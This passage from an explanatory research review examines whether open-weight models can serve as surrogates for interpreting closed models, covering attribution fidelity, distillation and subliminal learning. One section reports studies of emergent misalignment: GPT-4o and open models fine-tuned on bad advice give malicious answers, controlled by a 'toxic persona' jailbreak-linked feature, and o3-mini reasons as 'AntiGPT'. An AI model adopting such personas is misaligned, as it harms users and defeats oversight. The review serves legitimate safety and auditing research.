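The models agreed more on answers than on which text the answers depended on. Over all 55 pairs of models, attribution fidelity on BoolQ was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The drop was just as large between open models, which give identical results on every run, so random noise doesn't explain it. One possible reason is that deleting a word often leaves a broken sentence, and models may differ in how they respond to it.

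The ANLI figures are less reliable than those for BoolQ. The interfaces returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and on ANLI between 13.5% and 51% of the answer scores from each hosted model were missing, so the researchers substituted a low value. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on RACE, a multiple-choice benchmark. In the main text, attribution fidelity is higher than prediction fidelity (0.524 against 0.462), but in the appendix it is far lower (0.334 against 0.791).

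### How low is 0.404?

An r² of 0.404 corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.64. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, though very similar, had an attribution fidelity of only 0.56, and the best-matched pair of all eleven models reached 0.83. On BoolQ, fidelity was slightly higher between models in the same family, with a median of 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them.

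A closed model's answers also vary from run to run, which limits how well any surrogate can match them. Across five runs of the whole BoolQ experiment, GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs. Correcting for this kind of noise raised the median over all pairs from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

Gemini gave identical results in all five repeats, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from two months earlier, because the hosted model had changed. A surrogate that matches a closed model today may match it less well after an update that nobody outside the company can inspect.

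Two models' attributions can agree to some extent even if the models use the text differently. Deleting the question, for example, moves almost any model away from its answer. To estimate how much of the agreement arises this way, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences of the same type and position, on questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175, more than a third of the observed 0.451. For sentences in the passage, the shuffle left an r² of only 0.017, while the open-to-closed pairs had a median of 0.365, so the models' attributions do agree to some extent on which evidence matters.

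The results also leave out many of the closed models' most confident answers. If "false" isn't among the 19 tokens, the log-odds can't be computed, so the team dropped those cases on BoolQ. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, this removed about a quarter of the deletions. Filling in an extreme value instead would have lowered the open-to-closed median from 0.404 to 0.165, but the team considers that figure an artifact because the filled-in values were so large that they dominated the correlation. These data don't show how well a surrogate does on the missing cases.

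The researchers also tested rewriting the instructions instead of deleting text, giving all eleven models ten alternative system prompts on 400 ANLI questions. Average prediction fidelity rose from 0.385 to 0.480, so the better-structured prompts made the models' answers more alike. But the r² between the changes in the models' log-odds averaged only 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose log-odds agreed at 0.840 under these prompts, had an r² of 0.095 for the changes.

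### Attention agrees, but predicts little

The team had the weights of the five open models, so it could also compare their internals. On BoolQ, each model's average attention to each sentence had an r² of about 0.9 between models. The length of Δz, which measures how far a deletion moves the final vector, had an r² of 0.843.

An open model's average attention to a sentence accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. The figure is low partly because attention is never negative and so can't show whether a sentence favors "true" or "false". When the researchers ignored the sign of the attributions, it rose to 20%, or 12 to 14% on passage sentences. Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access-validity inversion", in which some signals that require the weights are less informative about what a model relies on than deletions that anyone can make through an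 interface.

An open model and a closed one attending to the same sentences is weak evidence that both models use those sentences in the same way. An attribution graph with frozen attention has the same problem, because the effect of an edge depends on what the heads copy as well as where they attend.

The main text explains the low attribution fidelity mostly by differences in direction. Two models' final vectors move by similar distances when a sentence is deleted, but the cosines between Δz and v agree poorly, with an r² of 0.201. The appendix weakens this explanation. On passage sentences, the agreement on cosines was even lower, at 0.137, yet the same pairs of open models had an attribution fidelity of 0.394. This is probably because many deletions hardly move the vector. Such tiny changes can have almost arbitrary directions, and they count as much as larger ones when cosines are compared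 but add almost nothing to the attributions.

The agreement on distance is also weaker than it looks. Deleting an instruction moves every model's vector a long way, and a sentence's type and position alone account for 0.681 of the r² of 0.843. On passage sentences, the r² is 0.599. For those sentences, though, distance accounts for 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, compared with 10.8% when the instructions and questions are included. An open model's internals can therefore give a fair idea of how much a piece of evidence matters to another model, though not which answer it favors.

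### Agreement on the answer inflates the comparison

The paper's main result is that models often reach the same answers for different reasons. That result depends heavily on mixing questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false".

Two models that agree only on the right answers can have almost the same prediction fidelity as the real open-to-closed pairs. Suppose each model has average log-odds of 10 on the "true" questions and −10 on the "false" ones, with a standard deviation of 5 within each group, and that the two models' log-odds are unrelated within each group. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the covariance between the models is 100 and the variance of each is 100 + 25 = 125. The correlation is therefore 100 / 125 = 0.8, and r² is 0.64.

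Attributions don't benefit in this way, since subtracting one log-odds value from another removes the average for the group. In the appendix, Chlenski and colleagues recalculated both scores for separate groups of questions. These are the medians for open-to-closed pairs:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
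| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models are right | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| Both are right, answer is "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both are right, answer is "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap between prediction fidelity and agreement on which sentences matter nearly closes within one answer class. When both models are also right, it reverses, and prediction fidelity is still higher in only 2 or 3 of the 55 pairs. Models that get a question right agree fairly well on which sentences matter but poorly on how confident to be.

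The two scores are on different scales, so they can't show by themselves that agreement on answers "overstates" agreement on reasons. The attribution fidelity of about 0.5 is more useful because it means that when both models are right, a surrogate's attributions account for roughly half the variation in the closed model's.

An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* in the conference listing called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for transferring mechanistic findings. The current abstract says only "insufficient", which fits the new table. Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because the pairs with the highest prediction fidelity nearly always had the highest attribution fidelity too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

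### Which prompts a surrogate can explain

Chlenski and colleagues found a sign of whether the surrogate is reliable on a given prompt, and it can be computed from the surrogate alone. They take the attribution of each passage sentence and reverse its sign if the surrogate answered "false", so that a positive number means the sentence favors the surrogate's answer. The largest of these numbers is the surrogate's support on that prompt. For example, if Qwen answers "false" with log-odds of −2, and deleting one sentence raises them to 1, that sentence has an attribution of −3. Reversing the sign gives 3, which is the support if no other sentence has a larger number.

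They ranked the BoolQ prompts by the support of Qwen 2.5 14B. On the top third, the sentence with the largest effect on Qwen's answer also had the largest effect on GPT-4o's in 82% of cases. Picking a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would be right 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's most influential sentence matched GPT-4o's only 47% of the time, so the rate over all prompts was about 59%.

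The pattern held for the other closed models. Qwen matched each of the six on 76 to 86% of the well-supported prompts, and the smaller and less accurate Llama 3.1 8B on 70 to 84%. Pairs of closed models agreed with each other about as often, on 78% of Qwen's well-supported prompts.

The surrogate's confidence did not help predict whether it would find the closed model's most influential sentence. Qwen found that sentence on 57% of prompts in the third where it was most confident, and on 61% of the rest. A model can be confident without relying on any one sentence in the passage, for instance when it can answer from the question alone.

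This is the study's strongest evidence for using open models as stand-ins, but it covers a narrow set of cases. The surrogate answered "true" on between 82% and 86% of the well-supported prompts. A true statement often appears in a single sentence of the passage, but a statement may be false because of something the passage leaves out, which deleting a sentence can't reveal. When Qwen answered "false", it matched the closed models on 53 to 68% of the well-supported prompts and 44 to 52% of the rest.

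The surrogate is also least helpful when a closed model makes a mistake. Qwen found the closed model's most influential sentence in 66 to 80% of the well-supported cases when it gave the same wrong answer, but in only 40 to 49% when it answered correctly. A surrogate is therefore reliable for investigating a closed model's failure only if it makes the same mistake.

### Studies with more favorable results

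Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report much better results for surrogates in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, where they used cheap models to explain expensive ones, including GPT-4o. They altered each prompt 1,000 times and fitted a simple model that predicts the answer from which parts of the prompt remain. An explanation's fidelity is how well it predicts the expensive model's answers to altered prompts. Explanations made with the cheap models had over 90% of the fidelity of those made with the expensive models themselves, at 9.5% of the cost.

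This is compatible with Meta's numbers because the test is easier. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its answer on 85 of 100 altered prompts. An explanation that always predicts the original answer then has a fidelity of 85%. If GPT-4o's own explanation has a fidelity of 90%, the uninformative one scores 94% as high. Two models can pass such a test without agreeing on which sentences matter most.

Liu and colleagues also kept a cheap model for a task only if a statistical test on at most 50 prompts showed that it reached 90% of the expensive model's fidelity. A result above 90% therefore partly reflects this rule. On each new prompt, they used the cheap model only if both models gave the same answer. The screening had a precision of at least 94%. The cheap models' explanations were also good enough for practical jobs, such as removing unneeded examples from GPT-4o's prompts without making its answers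 worse, though that job requires only a rough idea of which examples matter.

*Sightline* (2026) has an open model read the recorded calls that an application made to another model and summarize how data moved through them. The researchers used four open models and treated each in turn as closed, so they could compare another model's reading of its calls (the surrogate's) with its own. Across all twelve pairings, the surrogate scored between 4.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than the model reading its own calls. With Qwen3-8B as the surrogate, it beat simple word matching by 14.3 to 15.5 points. A surrogate may do well here because much of the answer is in the text. If a model's output repeats a customer's address from the prompt, any competent reader can see where the address came from, whatever mechanism copied it.

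Surrogates thus seem most reliable for questions that a reader could almost answer from the prompt and output alone, and much less reliable for estimating how strongly a closed model relies on each piece of evidence.

### From deletions to circuits

The Meta study compares which parts of the input two models depend on, not their circuits, and models can depend on the same input for different reasons. Deleting "Dallas" would change the answer of a model that goes through Texas and of one that goes directly from Dallas to the answer, so their attributions could match.

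A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Two models might take the same steps but weight them differently. Deletion can miss evidence if the passage states a fact twice, because removing either sentence leaves the other. Chlenski and colleagues advise against relying on deletions for claims about circuits, and they suggest comparing activation patching and learned features next.

Their method is also limited to tasks with a small set of possible answers. Log-odds compare two tokens, and there is no obvious equivalent for a paragraph of free text, a refusal or a long chain of reasoning. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the team had to use the log-probability of the correct word instead, and both prediction and attribution fidelity were only about 0.11. The log-odds separated true from false statements only in instruction-tuned models, while the base versions of Qwen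 stayed near zero at every size. All the surrogates were ready-made models, so the study doesn't show how well a surrogate trained to imitate its target would do.

### Closed models that can't be tested this way

Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because, they write, these don't give users any log-probabilities. This matches Anthropic's documentation for Claude. A table in *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* marks the log-probability setting as "Ignored", and a 2026 Chinese version of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, still does. So nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the log-odds for the model with the best-known attribution graphs.

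OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less clear-cut. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returns them when its reasoning is switched off, while requesting them from the original GPT-5 models causes an error. But in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user could get the log-probability of the token that GPT-5.2 had chosen, while the server failed when asked for the two or more candidates needed to compute log-odds. The same request worked on GPT-5.1.

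The newest models in OpenAI's documentation restrict log-probabilities further. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove log-probability settings unless reasoning is off. Users can turn reasoning off in the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even for the smaller models, a test using log-probabilities would measure the model only without reasoning, when its output might depend on the prompt differently.

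Sampling is a poor substitute for token probabilities when a model returns only text. Repeating the BoolQ experiment this way would take roughly 3 million queries per model, with about 30,800 prompts sampled 100 times each. The estimates would still be coarse, and the many prompts where the model always gives the same answer would yield no log-odds at all.

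## Can outsiders test an open model's circuit on a closed one, or build a closer copy?

An outsider can't search a closed model for a circuit, but can test whether the model answers as if it had one. The researcher finds the circuit in an open-weight model, uses it to predict the answers to new prompts, and sends those prompts to the closed model. The test is useful only if rival explanations predict different answers. For example, getting "Austin" for the Dallas question wouldn't distinguish between them.

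### A test for the Dallas shortcut

The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B have two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin", one through Texas and one direct. Adding a false premise to the prompt, such as "Imagine that Texas has moved its capital to Houston," could distinguish them. The route through Texas can pick up the new capital from the prompt, but the direct route has no step where the new fact could enter.

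The researcher then measures the log-odds of "Austin" over "Houston" on three questions. They ask for the capital of Texas, of the state containing Dallas, and of the state containing Muleshoe, a small Texas town that few texts mention together with Austin. With invented numbers, the predictions might be:

| Explanation | Texas | Muleshoe | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the route through Texas | −3 | −3 | −3 |
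| Route through Texas plus a shortcut | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Only direct associations | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Route through Texas, premise half ignored | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Texas question measures how much the model accepts the premise. A shortcut appears as a gap between the Dallas and Texas columns. A model that merely resists the premise gives higher numbers in both columns but no gap.

The researcher should try this on Gemma first, where they can check the answer by intervening on the model's features. Suppressing the Texas features leaves roughly what the shortcut contributes. If the cities with the largest remaining log-odds for their state capital aren't also the ones with the largest gaps, the prompts don't measure the shortcut, and there is no point in sending them to a closed model.

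If the test works in Gemma and GPT-4o has the same gaps for the same kinds of cities, this would be good evidence that GPT-4o's answer depends on the city's name in a way that bypasses the new fact about the state. It would not show that GPT-4o has "Dallas" and "Austin" features like Gemma's, or which layers contain the connection between them. The gaps could also have another explanation. The model might retrieve the old capital of Texas before it takes the premise into account, and "Dallas" might activate Texas earlier or more strongly than "Muleshoe" does. To limit this problem, the researcher could compare cities whose state the model is equally sure of but which differ in how often texts mention them together with the capital.

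If a closed model showed no gap, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might have no shortcut, or it might be so well trained to follow premises that the shortcut no longer affects its answer.

Claude returns no log-probabilities, so a researcher would have to count sampled answers. If Claude answered "Austin" in 30 of 100 samples for Dallas and 10 of 100 for Texas, the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 points and would probably not be chance. If the counts were 15 and 10, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.7 points and could easily be chance.

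### What two-step questions have shown in closed models

Another way to rule out a shortcut is to ask about facts that no text is likely to have linked. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked closed models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer without written reasoning. (Tesla died at 86, so the element is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The models are unlikely to have memorized these pairings, so the results are good evidence that both can take two steps internally. They don't show how the steps work, or that a model also takes two steps when a shortcut is available.

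Outsiders can go further with closed models that they are allowed to fine-tune, because they can choose which facts to teach the model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3 8B on invented facts, which no earlier training text could have connected. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

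A model may know both facts and have a circuit for combining facts of that kind, yet still not combine these two, so a failed test doesn't show that the circuit is missing. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate answer correctly but that the later layers don't use it. From the outside, this looks much like never reaching the intermediate answer.

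### Persona features in GPT-4o and open models

Researchers have studied one mechanism of this sort inside both a closed model and open ones. In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. They did not have an explanation for the behavior, and OpenAI's own researchers then examined the model's internals.

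Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They took the 1,000 features whose activations increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers.

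In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17 to 35% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. In all four, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusals and the assistant's identity became less active.

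Steering with about a fifth of the features the researchers tested could cause misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a jailbreak-persona feature that resembles the one in GPT-4o produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, even though the model had not had the harmful training. Features picked at random from the same list of increased features almost never caused misalignment. In the three models with reported averages, random features produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

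The match is closer than most in the previous sections, since both studies made the same comparison and found a similar feature with a similar effect. But Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates partly by looking for descriptions like those in the GPT-4o study, which made them more likely to find a match than a difference. Gemma 2 had three strong features that each caused a different kind of misalignment, from megalomania to rigid views on gender, while Llama and Qwen had few effective ones. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it from models that had learned it by fine-tuning.

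Both studies show that a direction inside the model changes the behavior, but neither traces a circuit showing which earlier units activate that direction on a given question. Wang and colleagues suggest that circuits may be needed to identify those units.

An outsider who started from the open models could have predicted GPT-4o's malicious answers, but other explanations would have predicted them too. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini showed a more specific sign. After training that rewarded bad advice, its chains of thought mentioned alternative identities such as "AntiGPT" more often, as one would expect from the persona account. This shows up only in the full chain of thought, which OpenAI's researchers could read. Jailbreak prompts written for open models often work on closed ones too, which is a sign of shared weaknesses but doesn't identify the mechanism.

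### Whether a student model copies the teacher's circuits

If existing open models are imperfect stand-ins for a closed model, an outsider might train a closer one through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The outsider can then study the student's weights, but tracing its circuits helps explain the closed model only if the student also acquires the teacher's mechanisms.

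Most evidence comes from the twelve-layer GPT-2 and its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) traced how both models continue a sequence of numbers. Both had one attention head that detects numbers, one that moves them to the end of the prompt, and one that finds the number to increase. The student depended far more on each of these heads. Disabling the head that finds the number to increase cut the teacher's log-odds by 35% and the student's by 78%. The student had also merged the work of two of the teacher's MLPs into one, and it lacked the teacher's head for detecting repeated items.

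Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two models, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, on two circuits. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, worse than guessing. No head in DistilGPT-2 did the job of the GPT-2 heads that copy the right name. On "greater than", DistilGPT-2 kept 88% of GPT-2's performance. Head 1 in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in layer 9 of GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that DistilGPT-2 moved the mechanism into an earlier layer.

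A simpler explanation is that DistilGPT-2 may have inherited the head, since it started training as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. The three heads that Haskins and Adams matched support this, because each has the same number in the teacher and the student (4, 11 and 1). With 12 heads in each layer, that would happen by chance about once in 1,728 cases. Outsiders can't start a replica from Claude's own layers, so these two studies probably overestimate how much of a closed model's circuitry would survive in a replica.

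Matching scores can also be misleading. Haskins and Adams score the similarity of two models by pairing each teacher component with its closest student component and averaging, over all pairs,

similarity × (1 − difference in importance).

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and importances of 1.0 and 0.7 contributes 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92, although the reported averages imply that the student's log-odds favored the wrong name. Two models can therefore score above 0.9 even when one has lost a whole circuit. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and are not a teacher-student pair, still scored 0.77 on number sequences.

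Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tested students that did not begin as copies of the teacher's layers. They trained Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to imitate a version with 8 billion on questions such as which object is in which box. Training the smaller student on the teacher's answers improved its accuracy but barely made its circuit heads more like the teacher's. Their similarity, measured by CKA, rose from 0.37 to 0.41, while heads with no corresponding role scored 0.30 to 0.35.

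Adding a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between corresponding heads raised the figure to 0.71, though this is partly guaranteed because the training optimized for it. Disrupting individual heads and measuring the effect on the answer gives better evidence. The rank correlation between the importance of the student's heads and that of the teacher's was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone, and 0.55 with the extra term. The method works, but it requires the teacher's activations, so only a closed model's developer could use it to make a faithful replica.

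### What passes only between related models

A student model can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the teacher's answers. Cloud and others told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls. They found that this subliminal learning works mainly when both models start from the same weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls acts roughly like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers installs a similar vector in the student, but the vector has the same meaning only if the student represents concepts in the same way. Adding a vector from the open-weight model OLMo to its own activations made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict. A vector did help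 with prediction between two OLMo models from the same family.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require shared weights. They trained many student models with different settings and counted the runs in which a student ended up preferring the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

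| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect transfers between unrelated models, but much more weakly. In Pythia, starting weights mattered more than the order of the training text. In the OLMo models, sharing the training text mattered at least as much as sharing the starting weights.

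Skills show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that could count letters in words wrote answers to unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student based on the same Qwen model as the teacher improved at counting letters by 16.8 points. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

The size of the effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared in larger models when they updated all the weights instead of a small added set, known as a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues found the effect with full updates, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

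A replica made by training an unrelated open model on a closed model's outputs will probably learn the closed model's answers but little of how it represents things. In principle, an outsider could also use the effect to look for related models. If a closed model were told to love owls, and training an open model on numbers it wrote strongly changed the open model's preferences, the two would probably share starting weights. Finding no effect would not show that the models are unrelated, because Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1 even when teacher and student were the same model.

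### Permission, and open models from the same laboratory

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so anyone who wants to train a replica has to check whether the terms allow it. Outsiders also have less to train on than a developer. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with less training when the student model learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and outsiders can't get those probabilities from Claude.

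An open model from the same company may already serve as a replica. OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss models alongside its closed GPT models, and Google publishes Gemma alongside Gemini. Both open families have transcoders, so a researcher could find a circuit in Gemma 3 and test the prediction on Gemini. Models from the same company may share training data, methods and staff, which makes shared mechanisms more likely, especially for behavior that the company's own training produces, such as refusals.

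Two models from the same developer aren't necessarily more alike than models from different developers. Chlenski and colleagues found that GPT-4o's log-odds agreed slightly better with those of Llama 3.3 70B (0.852) than with those of GPT-4.1 (0.838). Their study didn't include gpt-oss or Gemma, so the next step would be to test whether Gemma explains Gemini better than an equally capable Qwen model does. If it doesn't, researchers studying Gemini have no reason to prefer Gemma just because Google made both.

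Outsiders can look for signs of distillation too. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that compares recurring sentence patterns in a model's answers with those of candidate teachers. The patterns remained after further training by preference optimization and reinforcement learning. But the method works only if the true teacher is among the candidates, and it became much less accurate when the candidates included several closely related models. It might indicate that a model learned from some GPT model, but with much less certainty about which one.

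### Access from inside

A developer can find signs of misalignment in a closed model that outsiders can't. In the persona study, Wang and colleagues mixed different amounts of bad data into GPT-4o's fine-tuning. The model gave misaligned answers only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. An outsider who asked the 5% model the same questions would have found nothing wrong.

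Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew which behavior to look for, could produce it easily, and were comparing models before and after a short period of training. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would notice a problem nobody had thought of.

Developers can report such results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. A claim that a feature controls a behavior is much easier to judge if the card also gives the number of prompts, the failures, and the effect of random features of the same strength. Without these, readers can't tell whether a result is typical or the best example.

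Outside auditors could learn more about a closed model without receiving its weights. Chlenski and colleagues propose that a test of a surrogate should require no more access to the closed model than is needed to check the claim, and the same rule could apply to audits. To measure how much a model's answer to the Dallas question depends on its representation of Texas, an auditor could write 200 such questions and have the developer return the log-odds before and after suppressing the features for each intermediate state. For emergent misalignment, one number per model might be enough, because the average increase in activation of the most relevant features on a single prompt separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones.

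Under this arrangement, the developer would choose the feature dictionary and its labels, so the auditor should fix the prompts, features and success criterion before seeing any results, and ask for random features as a control. The developer could also run the experiment on a different version of the model than the public uses. If the public model's interface returns log-probabilities, the auditor can check this by sending it the same prompts and comparing the log-odds with the developer's figures for the unchanged model.
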